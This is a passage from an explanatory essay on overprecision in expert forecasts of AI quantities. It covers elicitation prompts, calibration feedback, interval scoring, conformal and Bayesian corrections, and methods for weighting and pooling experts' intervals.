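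Participants in these experiments did not give intervals. Walters and colleagues suggest trying the prompt on intervals, but it could backfire, since Hu and Simmons found that spelling out the whole range of outcomes usually made people more confident. The prompt also relies on forecasters knowing enough to identify the relevant unknowns. Someone who doesn't know that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium won't list a country's uranium supply as an unknown. Similarly, the XPT forecasters did not mention that unreleased AI models might have cost far more than published ones. Organisers can add such items to the form, but this may steer everyone towards the same few considerations.

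### Imagining a different future

The best evidence for any of these prompts comes from *Unpacking the Future* (Jain and colleagues, 2013). In laboratory and field experiments, some with professionals forecasting in their own fields, the researchers drew people's attention to dates between the present and the target date. Reminding people that one month and two months from now come before three months from now widened their three-month intervals. Calibration also improved, and the forecasts were better overall even after allowing for the loss of precision. A single intermediate date brought a substantial benefit.

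Few business quantities change tenfold in three months, so it is unclear how much the method would help with five-year forecasts of AI. It might help more, because people who think about each stage could notice how growth compounds. But they could also make their ranges too narrow by assuming that fast and slow years will cancel out, because outcomes vary much more when a growth rate persists. A form that divides the period should therefore include a question about whether fast growth in the first stage would make fast growth more likely in the next.

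Another approach is to have experts imagine that they were wrong. Brown (2019), in *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating*, recommends it to people who estimate the cost of American military projects. The analyst asks the expert to suppose that the true figure is above the upper bound, explain why, identify the mistaken assumptions and decide whether to raise the bound. This is a version of the psychologist Gary Klein's premortem, in which people assume a failure and then explain it.

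Brown cites research in which questioning people's first answers made them consider knowledge they had overlooked, but gives no hit rates for asking experts to explain how the truth could lie outside their range. This prompt also gives experts a reason to widen the range but never to narrow it.

Letting people fail may also lead them to question their assumptions. In *The effect of challenging people's fundamental assumptions about a task* (Yuviler-Gavish, Faran and Berman, 2023), 120 engineering students predicted which of two sets of cards a computer player would choose. The computer chose red sets for the first 60 rounds, then switched to purple without warning for half the students. After working out the new rule, these students looked at each result for an average of 0.8 seconds before moving on, compared with 0.6 seconds for the others.

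Yuviler-Gavish and colleagues treat the longer pause as a sign of less overprecision. This is weak evidence, because the students did not take longer to decide, a follow-up task showed no effect, and nobody gave a range. The idea could still be adapted to intervals by having experts forecast a disguised historical record before they forecast AI. The record would be one in which the trend suddenly changes, as it did for the cost of wind power after 2015.

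### Training and feedback

Experts might also learn to give better intervals through practice. Brown's review covers 17 surveys of business and engineering experts, with about 21,000 predictions. The hit rate was below the stated probability in every survey and never exceeded 70 percent. Most of these predictions came from the finance executives, managers and IT professionals described earlier, so the review does not independently confirm their results.

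In a 2013 study included in the review, Goldenson and Stoddard asked graduate students with industry experience to give ranges for the code length and labour of completed software projects. The students were supposed to be 100 percent sure of their ranges, but only 10 percent of the first set contained the true value. That share rose to 50 percent after the students learned that they were overconfident, and to 70 percent after another round of feedback.

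Software projects range from thousands of lines of code to many millions, so this is closer to forecasting AI quantities than most of the research. But the three rounds produced only 290 predictions, and hit rates alone don't show that the later ranges were more useful.

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial online course on seventy Canadian intelligence analysts. Over three to four hours, the analysts practised on general-knowledge questions, saw the correct answers and learned how their hit rates compared with their stated confidence. They also learned to start with extremely wide ranges, use a premortem and check their answers with an imaginary bet.

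Suppose an expert says they are 95 percent sure that an AI company's revenue will be below $400 billion. The expert chooses between winning $1,000 if the forecast is right and winning $1,000 by spinning a wheel with a 95 percent chance of success. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 95 percent sure and should raise the $400 billion limit. If they prefer to bet on the forecast, the limit is too high. The expert adjusts it until the two bets seem equally attractive, then does the same for the lower end of the range.

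The analysts gave 90 percent intervals for the populations of 20 cities before and after the course. Judging from Kelly and Mandel's averages, the share of intervals that contained the true population rose from between 35 and 50 percent to between 60 and 80 percent, still short of 90 percent. City populations can differ by a factor of ten or more, and some analysts were uncomfortable with large numbers. One repeatedly gave figures above 10 billion, more than the world's population.

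The analysts also answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. They were underconfident on these before the course and even more so afterwards. Improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts had become less confident in general instead of getting better at judging how much they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because most analysts took the second test within a few days of the course.

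Other research on feedback is more encouraging, though inconsistent. Kelly and Mandel distinguish between outcome feedback, which gives people the correct answers, and performance feedback, which compares their hit rate with their stated confidence. Several studies have found that performance feedback improves calibration. In one of them, *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), Bolger and Önkal-Atay asked people for ranges for the future values of time series, a task much like forecasting revenue from past figures. Outcome feedback has sometimes helped and sometimes pushed people into underconfidence. Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are unusually well calibrated, and all of them quickly find out whether they were right.

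### Getting feedback on slow quantities

Forecasters of AI rarely get quick, clear feedback. Someone who forecasts training compute for the end of 2031 will wait five years for a single outcome. By then the expert may have changed jobs, and training methods may have changed so much that the lesson is out of date. Companies also seldom publish how much compute they use, so the outcome itself may be an estimate with a wide range.

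Organisers can give experts faster feedback by asking questions that resolve within months. They might ask about next quarter's spending on data centres, the rental price of a particular chip in three months, or the estimated compute of the largest model released within six months. Twenty questions a quarter would give each expert 80 results a year.

Even twenty results can mislead, as the scoring rule taught in the analysts' course shows. Trainees learned that a score below 14 out of 20 on 90 percent intervals probably meant overconfidence, but a person whose true hit rate is 60 percent would score 14 or more about a quarter of the time. AI quantities also tend to move together, so experts should see their results over several quarters and unrelated subjects before they change their habits.

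Short-run practice teaches experts how much a quantity varies from one quarter to the next, but a five-year forecast depends far more on how well they know the trend. To practise longer forecasts, experts could study the first few years of a disguised historical record and give an interval for a date five years later. The organiser could reveal the answer the same day. The records would have to include technologies that stalled as well as ones that took off, because experts who practised only on successes such as solar power and DNA sequencing might learn to raise the upper ends of their intervals on every question.

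### A prompt sequence for training compute

The following form combines several of these prompts for a forecast five years ahead.

1. "How many arithmetic operations will the largest AI training run completed by 31 December 2031 have used? Include unreleased models. Our estimate for the largest run so far is [figure and source], which could be too high or too low by a factor of three."
2. "Name two things you don't know that would help you most with this forecast."
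3. "Give a figure that you are 95 percent sure the true value will exceed. Give a figure that you are 95 percent sure it will not exceed. Then give your median."
4. "Think about the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. If training compute had grown unusually fast by 2029, would you expect it to keep doing so?"
5. "Suppose the true value is ten times your median. What happened? How likely is a value at least that high?"
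6. "Suppose instead that the true value is one-tenth of your median. What happened? How likely is a value at least that low?"
7. "Give your three figures again. You may widen the range, narrow it or leave it alone."

The fifth and sixth prompts should appear on separate pages, in random order, so that experts don't give less thought to whichever comes second. Each prompt also asks for a probability, which the organiser can check against the expert's range.

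Suppose an expert's first answers are 10, 100 and 500 times the compute of today's largest run. When asked about 1,000 times, the expert imagines AI revenue growing so fast that companies can pay for far bigger data centres, and puts the chance of exceeding 1,000 times at 8 percent. That contradicts the original range, which left only a 5 percent chance of anything above 500 times. The 95th fractile therefore has to be above 1,000 times, and the expert raises it to 1,500.

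When asked what could keep the result below 10 times, the expert imagines companies using most of their chips to run models instead of training them, and gives this a 3 percent chance. The original range put 5 percent below 10 times, so the expert raises the lower end to 15 times. A premortem alone would not have produced that correction. The final range of 15 to 1,500 times is still wider than the first.

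Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. It would take too long for a survey with dozens of quantities, so an organiser should save it for the few that matter most.

### Wider ranges and suggested answers

Experts who go through such a sequence may learn only that the organisers prefer wide ranges. Something similar seems to have happened to the intelligence analysts, who became less confident even in answers they had already been underconfident about. If every range grows by the same proportion, the organiser could get the same result by multiplying the original ranges, without putting the experts through the sequence.

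Walters and colleagues' results suggest that prompts don't have to make people more cautious across all questions, but those results come from multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. An organiser can check by including some questions on which experts already give good ranges, such as a company's revenue for a quarter that is nearly over. If the prompts widen those ranges as much as the ranges for five-year forecasts, they are only making people more cautious. Kelly and Mandel found the problem with the analysts' course through a similar comparison, and would have missed it if they had tested only intervals.

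A related complaint is that honest ranges can be too wide to use. One reader of *The case for overconfidence is overstated* had practised calibration with friends and learned to be much less confident, but found 90 percent intervals useless for big decisions. The reader argued that an honest interval for a new career runs from a complete waste of time to a great success. This is true of some decisions, but a narrower interval would only hide the risk. A power company can still use a wide range by comparing the cost of building too much with the cost of building too little. Organisers can use a score that penalises width to discourage experts from widening their ranges more than their uncertainty justifies.

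A more specific worry is that the figure of ten in the prompts could influence how wide experts make their ranges. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. If a random number can have that much influence, a number chosen by the organisers could easily lead experts to give ranges from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. Using the same factor in both directions may avoid pushing the median up or down, but it does not prevent this effect on the width of the ranges.

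Organisers can measure how much the factor in a prompt influences experts' ranges by randomly giving each expert a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If the final ranges widen with the factor, the prompts should drop it and ask about a value "far above" or "far below" the range. Organisers also have each expert's range from before any factor appeared, so they can later compare the hit rates and widths of the original and final ranges, and go back to the original ones if the prompts did not improve them.

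## Checking, pooling and correcting the intervals

Most AI surveys produce too few outcomes to compare the hit rates of two sets of ranges. An organiser who treats seven or fewer hits out of ten as proof that an expert's 90% ranges are overconfident will wrongly flag about one well-calibrated expert in fourteen, and will miss many experts whose ranges are too narrow.

| Rule for flagging an expert's 90 percent intervals | True hit rate 90%: chance of a flag | True hit rate 70%: chance of a flag | True hit rate 50%: chance of a flag |
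|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer hits out of 10 | 7% | 62% | 95% |
| 15 or fewer out of 20 | 4% | 76% | 99% |
| 32 or fewer out of 40 | 4% | 94% | Over 99% |

AI quantities tend to surprise people together, which makes every test in the table weaker. If hits on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell the organiser as much about the hit rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty questions are worth about four, and no number of questions is ever worth more than five. Adding a question about electricity use or house building helps more than adding another about AI revenue, as long as the experts know something about it.

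Having many forecasters doesn't make up for having few questions. AI Digest's 906 intervals covered only seven outcomes. If the intervals were all independent, the margin of error on their 77.5 percent hit rate would be under 3 percentage points. Averaging the seven questions' hit rates instead gives 76.7 percent with a margin of about 10 points, and even that assumes the seven outcomes were unrelated.

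The side on which an expert's misses fall helps to distinguish intervals that are too narrow from intervals that are too high or too low. A few misses prove little, since four will all fall on the same side one time in eight by chance. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) reproduces a longer record with signs of both faults, in which an expert on space debris gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of radar-tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years. The expert's medians rose smoothly from 242 to 680, while the actual numbers fluctuated between 12 and 823. Eighteen outcomes fell outside the intervals, twelve below and six above, so the intervals were too narrow. Seventeen of the 26 outcomes were also below the expert's medians, which suggests that the intervals were too high as well.

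### Scoring width and misses together

Unlike a hit rate, the interval score takes account of an interval's width and the size of any miss. For a 90 percent interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

(u − l) + 20 × (the distance by which y lies below l or above u).

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, times a multiplier. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, so it is 10 for an 80 percent interval. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how to use the score for COVID-19 forecasts.

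Take the two ranges for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 from the earlier example, when the outcome was $30.4 billion.

| Interval | Score in billions of dollars | Score in base-ten logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| $8bn to $24bn | 16 + 20 × 6.4 = 144 | 0.48 + 20 × 0.103 = 2.53 |
| $8bn to $32bn | 24 | 0.60 |

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* divides the score into the range's width, a penalty for forecasting too high and a penalty for forecasting too low. For the first range, the penalty for forecasting too low makes up 128 of the 144 points. Totalling each part over many questions shows whether an expert's misses are mostly on one side and how much they add to the score.

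Experts get the best expected score by reporting their honest fractiles. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds one point for width, but removes 20 penalty points if the outcome is above the new upper end. This improves the expected score as long as the expert thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than one in twenty. The best upper end is therefore the 95th fractile, and the same reasoning puts the lower end at the 5th.

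The 95th percentile is still the best answer on a log scale. The expert now considers a small step in the logarithm instead of in dollars, but the step still adds one unit to the penalty and still removes 20 if the outcome is higher, and the chance of that doesn't depend on the scale.

The scale changes how much each question counts. For example, an interval for a start-up's revenue might be too low by a factor of two, while one for a large company's revenue is too low by 1 percent.

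| Interval | Outcome | Score in billions of dollars | Score in base-ten logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05bn to $0.1bn | $0.2bn | 2.05 | 6.32 |
| $50bn to $100bn | $101bn | 70 | 0.39 |

If errors were averaged in dollars, the large company would dominate the average however badly an expert did on start-ups. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* recommends logarithms for quantities that grow exponentially, because the score then measures relative error and shows how well people forecast growth. If everyone knows today's revenue, an error in the logarithm of future revenue equals the error in the logarithm of the growth factor.

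When a count might be zero, that paper adds one to it before taking the logarithm. For revenue, this makes the score depend on the units. Adding one to a figure in dollars changes almost nothing, but adding one to a figure in billions of dollars makes start-ups with revenue of $100 million and $200 million look nearly the same.

Changing the scale can also change which expert scores better. Suppose revenue is $20 billion, and one expert said $1 billion to $30 billion while another said $15 billion to $60 billion. Both ranges contain the true value, so the narrower one scores better. The first is narrower in dollars (29 against 45, in billions), but the second is narrower in base-10 logarithms (0.60 against 1.48). *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) finds similar reversals in other distance-based scores and questions their use as guides for decisions.

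The logarithmic score avoids these reversals because it depends only on the probability density a forecaster put on the actual outcome. But it needs a full distribution, so an organiser with only three fractiles would have to fit a curve, and the score would partly depend on the curve chosen. For most surveys it is simpler to keep the interval score and announce the scale before anyone answers. A logarithmic scale suits most AI quantities, though a dollar scale is better for a buyer whose losses are proportional to the error in dollars.

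Surveys that also ask for a median or quartiles often use the weighted interval score, which combines the score for each interval with the error in the median. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes software that calculates it. The usual weights give the 90 percent interval's score a tenth of the weight of the median's error. If an expert gave a median of 16 and a 90 percent interval of 8 to 32, and the outcome was 30.4, the median's error would account for more than four-fifths of the total. An organiser who cares about the ends of the range should therefore report the 90 percent interval's score separately.

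### When the outcome is itself an estimate

All these checks require knowing the true value, and usually only the company knows how much compute it used to train a model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that public estimates of the training compute for the company's models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

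The correction could be large. In a discussion that backslashN (2026) began in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates from outside the companies, had put the first training run of Claude Opus 4.x at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the announcement, Nesov guessed that the run had used about half as many chips, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Since those chips do about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the two changes lower the estimate by a factor of about four, to around 7.5 × 10²⁵.

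If the lower figure is right, an organiser who relied on the earlier estimate would have wrongly recorded a miss for an expert whose range was 3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The same error would have occurred on every question about Anthropic's models that used estimates with the same bias, and the expert's ranges would have looked overconfident and too low.

Kaplan's statement does not settle such a question either, because it gives an upper limit instead of a figure and covers most of the year's models but does not specify which ones. If a model is definitely under the limit, an organiser can count a range entirely above 10²⁶ as a miss, but can't yet score a range from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵.

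When an estimate of the outcome has a known margin of error and no known bias, the organiser can count a range as a partial hit. Suppose the best estimate is 10²⁶ operations, with a 90 percent chance that it is within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, a range of 3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ has about an 81 percent chance of containing the true value, so it counts as 0.81 of a hit. This works less well when the same people estimated all the outcomes, because their errors will not cancel out.

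The other approach is to ask what figure a named database will show on a given date. That question always has an answer, but experts then have to allow for the database's errors as well as their own. An expert might be 90 percent sure that their estimate is within a factor of five of the true value, and 90 percent sure that the database's figure is within a factor of three of the true value. If the two errors are independent, the expert's 90 percent range for the database's figure should run from one-seventh of their estimate to seven times their estimate.

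### Widening every interval by the same factor

Once an organiser knows how often a group's intervals miss, the simplest correction is to stretch all of them. If 90 percent intervals contain the outcome only half the time, and errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the intervals need to be about 2.44 times as long on that scale to contain the outcome 90 percent of the time.

For a range of 10 to 100, the middle on a log scale is 31.6 and each end is half an order of magnitude away. Multiplying that distance by 2.44 gives 1.22 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.6, so the corrected range is 1.9 to 525.

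| Hit rate of the original 90 percent intervals | Multiply the log width by | A range of 10 to 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 7.2 to 139 |
| 70% | 1.59 | 5.1 to 197 |
| 60% | 1.95 | 3.3 to 300 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.9 to 525 |
| 40% | 3.14 | 0.9 to 1,170 |

The factor is only as reliable as the hit rate used to calculate it. An expert with ten hits on twenty independent questions could easily have a true hit rate anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, so the right factor could be from 1.6 to 4.3. With a factor of 4.3, a range of 10 to 100 would become 0.2 to 4,300.

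An organiser can estimate the factor more precisely by dividing each outcome's distance from the expert's median by the distance the expert allowed for. If the errors follow a bell curve, twenty questions are enough to narrow the factor to between about 1.9 and 3.5. But one extreme outcome can badly distort this measure, whereas it counts as only one miss in a hit rate.

Individual forecasters can correct their own ranges in the same way. They first write down a best guess and a range that seems reasonable, without allowing for overconfidence. They assume this range contains the truth about a third of the time, as quartile ranges did in early experiments, and make it 1.5 times as long on a log scale to get a 50 percent interval. Tripling that interval's length on the same scale gives a 95 percent interval. The first range should be uncorrected because forecasters who know about overconfidence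 may otherwise widen it twice.

The rule's result depends heavily on the assumption that rough ranges contain the truth a third of the time. For example, a forecaster might give a rough range of $50 billion to $200 billion for an AI company's revenue. Under that assumption, the 90 percent interval should be about $7 billion to $1,400 billion. If such ranges contain the truth half the time, $18 billion to $540 billion is enough. A forecaster with no record of past ranges can't tell which rate applies.

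### Correcting location and each end separately

Stretching an interval around its middle can't fix a location error, and it treats both ends alike. Clemen and Lichtendahl's model estimates a separate correction for the median and for each end. If L, R and U are the expert's 5th, 50th and 95th fractiles, the corrected ones are

R* = βR

L* = R* − a(R − L)

U* = R* + b(U − R).

A calibrated expert would have β, a and b all equal to 1. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a wide spread of possible values for the three numbers and then gives more weight to those that fit the expert's record.

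For the expert on space debris, the central estimates were 0.41 for β, 2.07 for a and 7.73 for b, which means the medians should have been less than half as high, the lower part of each range twice as long and the upper part almost eight times as long. Correction changed the expert's fractiles for the following year from 572, 712 and 865 to 2, 335 and 1,490.

A second version of the model treats experts as members of a group and uses each one's errors to help correct the others. It can even correct someone with no track record. After being fitted to all seven experts in the study, it changed a newcomer's estimates of 400, 450 and 500 to 38, 417 and 1,202. This is useful for AI surveys, where few people have answered enough questions for their forecasts to be corrected from their own answers alone.

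Clemen and Lichtendahl do not give the outcome for the following year, so their example shows how large a correction can be but not whether it is accurate. Their model also adds and subtracts in ordinary units, which can push the lower end of an interval below zero, and it handles this by concentrating probability at zero. Applying the three corrections to the logarithm of revenue or compute would avoid this problem.

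Conformal adjustment requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. For each past question, the organiser records how far the outcome lay outside the interval, using a negative number if it lay inside. With nine past questions, the organiser takes the largest of these numbers and extends both ends of every new interval by that amount. If distances are measured on a log scale and the worst outcome was 2.5 times the upper end, a new range of 10 to 100 becomes 4 to 250.

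Extending a new range by the largest miss on nine past questions gives it at least a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome, provided that the new question comes from the same source as the old ones. The new miss is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten by size, so it has only a one-in-ten chance of being the largest. With nineteen past questions, the organiser can use the second-largest miss instead. With eight or fewer, no finite extension guarantees 90 percent.

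Epstein and colleagues tried the method on the language models that had done badly on FermiEval. They learned the adjustment from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. Hit rates came close to the stated levels. The average interval score, which penalizes width and was measured in powers of ten, fell by about 25 percent for 90 percent intervals and 59 percent for 99 percent intervals, so the adjusted intervals were better despite being wider.

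In its basic form, the method widens every interval by the same factor at each end. With a factor of 2.5, a range of 10 to 100 for next decade's revenue would become 4 to 250, and a range of 10 to 11 for next month's would become 4 to 27.5, which is too wide to be useful. An organiser can avoid this by measuring each miss as a multiple of the interval's width.

### When a correction does not carry over

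All of these corrections assume that experts will make the same mistakes on the new questions as on the old. Epstein and colleagues could rely on that because both halves of their test came from one collection of school science competition questions. An organiser can't rely on it when applying a correction learned from forecasts of next-quarter revenue to forecasts of training compute in 2031, because experts with good short-term intervals can still be far too confident about the longer term.

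Correcting forecasts by shifting their medians is riskier still. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for spending on the largest AI experiment was about a fifth of the figure that resolved a similar question. Multiplying all their medians by five would have corrected that forecast, but it would also have moved their carbon capture forecast from 32 times too high to about 160 times too high.

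Experts may also change their forecasts if they expect them to be corrected. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 warning that an expert who suspects a correction may end up with the analyst "on the escalator to perdition". If experts know that the organiser will double the width of their ranges, some will halve their ranges first. Others will hear about past overconfidence and widen their ranges themselves, and the organiser will then widen them again. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong answer to Savage, but think most experts would rather have accurate forecasts attributed to them.

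Organisers can limit errors in the correction by estimating it from questions with similar subjects, time horizons and wording, and by testing it on questions they held back. They should also publish the original answers next to the corrected ones, since readers may trust the experts more than the correction.

### Weighting experts by their record

An organiser can give more weight to the experts who perform best instead of changing experts' intervals. Roger Cooke's classical model does this by scoring experts on seed questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

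The best seed questions have answers that nobody knows until shortly after the survey. For AI spending, an organiser could use figures that companies will report next month. Questions about the past are acceptable if experts are unlikely to know the answers. Earlier guidance was to use eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or longer with up to 35 real questions.

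The three fractiles divide the possible values into four parts, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the outcomes. If sᵢ is the share that actually fell in part i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and M is the number of seed questions, the test calculates

2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The result is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least that large. The example below uses ten questions.

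| Outcomes in the four parts, from lowest to highest | Hits | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 0.006 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.001 |

The last expert has a perfect hit rate but gets the worst score because every outcome was above the expert's median. The test can therefore detect location errors that don't show up in a hit rate. But it is crude with only ten questions, and Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between experts who score above about 0.05. In studies before 2006, 73 percent of 322 experts scored below that level.

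Very wide intervals barely lower the calibration score, so the model adds an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that extends slightly beyond all the experts' answers. The score measures how much an expert's distribution differs from one spread evenly over that range. If pᵢ is the probability the expert assigns to part i of the range and rᵢ is the share of the range that part covers, the score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ).

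"Evenly" can mean equal probability for intervals of equal width (a uniform background) or for intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio (a log-uniform background). The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the background range is 1 to 10,000.

| Expert's fractiles | Upper end ÷ lower end | Information score, uniform | Information score, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 100, 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
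| 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

On the uniform background, the first expert looks far more informative despite being unsure by a factor of 100, because small numbers take up so little of the range. Hanea and Nane suggest using the log-uniform background when answers span more than four orders of magnitude, a rule of thumb they say rests on experience rather than theory. In this example, the uniform background already gives a misleading answer at exactly four orders of magnitude. An analyst who expects experts to think in ratios should use the log-uniform background for much shorter ranges too.

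Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.002 and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 3. Their weights are 76, 23 and 1 percent, so the expert with the narrowest ranges has almost no influence. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight, and choose the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

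Hanea and Nane compared weighted forecasts with equally weighted ones in 63 studies that had at least ten seed questions. The weighted forecast was clearly better calibrated in 51 percent of the studies, clearly worse in 8 percent and about the same in the rest. It was also more informative in the vast majority of them. But the comparison used the same seed questions that set the weights, which favours the weighted forecast. Hanea and Nane report that tests on separate questions have reached similar conclusions.

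For AI forecasts, the method has the same weakness as any correction, because accuracy on next month's figures may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2031. It can also fail when every expert does badly. If all of them score below 0.0001, one who scores only slightly higher than the rest may get all the weight. Hanea and Nane advise equal weights in that case.

### Averaging fractiles or mixing distributions

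Whatever the weights, the organiser has to choose how to combine the experts' answers. One way is to average their 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles separately. The other is to mix their distributions by averaging the probability they give to each possible value. This is equivalent to picking an expert at random and drawing a value from that expert's distribution.

The methods differ most when experts disagree. Suppose two experts forecast a company's revenue in billions of dollars, and both have lognormal distributions.

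| | 5th fractile | Median | 95th fractile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Second expert | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Average of fractiles, in dollars | 105 | 210 | 420 |
| Average of fractiles, on a log scale | 45 | 89 | 179 |
| Mixture | 12 | 89 | 686 |

Averaging on a log scale gives a range of 45 to 179, which each expert thinks has only about a 3 percent chance of containing the true value. The mixture keeps both opinions, but neither expert thinks its median of 89 is likely. When a panel splits into two camps, the organiser should show both instead of publishing only a combined interval.

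Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' distributions into a mixture to describe the range of opinion on the LEAP panel. For the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles were 9 and 28 percent. The same percentiles of the mixture were 7.3 and 34.6 percent, about 1.4 times as far apart. This is roughly what we should expect if individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts contribute equally to the variance, because doubling the variance widens the range by a factor of about the square root of 2, or 1.41.

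Mixing forecasts can make the combined interval too wide. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) that mixing well-calibrated forecasts in this way gives a miscalibrated one. If every expert has already allowed for being wrong, adding their disagreement counts some of the same uncertainty twice.

The panel's experts seem to have stated too little uncertainty. An expert can be wrong because the group's average is wrong or because the expert differs from that average, and calibrated experts would on average state enough uncertainty to cover both. For working hours in 2030, the mixture had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 53 percent of the variance coming from individual uncertainty and 47 percent from disagreement. Individual uncertainty was only slightly larger than disagreement, so it allows for an error of only about 5 points in the group's average.

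Across all the panel's questions, disagreement among the experts slightly exceeded their individual uncertainty (51 percent against 49). If that holds for a typical question, the experts' ranges would be slightly too narrow even if the group's average were always exactly right. This is not conclusive, because the split depends on the curves that Murphy and colleagues fitted to three percentiles, and some of the disagreement may come from experts reading the questions differently.

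When experts are overprecise, combining their forecasts in a mixture widens the interval, but usually not enough. Suppose each expert's 90 percent intervals contain the outcome half the time, individual uncertainty and disagreement are equal, and all the distributions are bell curves on a log scale.

| Interval | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| One expert's own | 50% |
| Average of the experts' fractiles | 54% |
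| Mixture | 70% |
| Mixture, then widened by a factor of 1.57 | 90% |
| Each expert's interval widened by a factor of 2.44, then mixed | 95% |

The last row overshoots because widening each expert's interval already corrects for the disagreement between experts, and mixing the widened intervals adds that disagreement again. An organiser who plans to publish a pooled interval should therefore pool the answers to past questions in the same way, check how often those pooled intervals missed, and base the widening factor on that miss rate.
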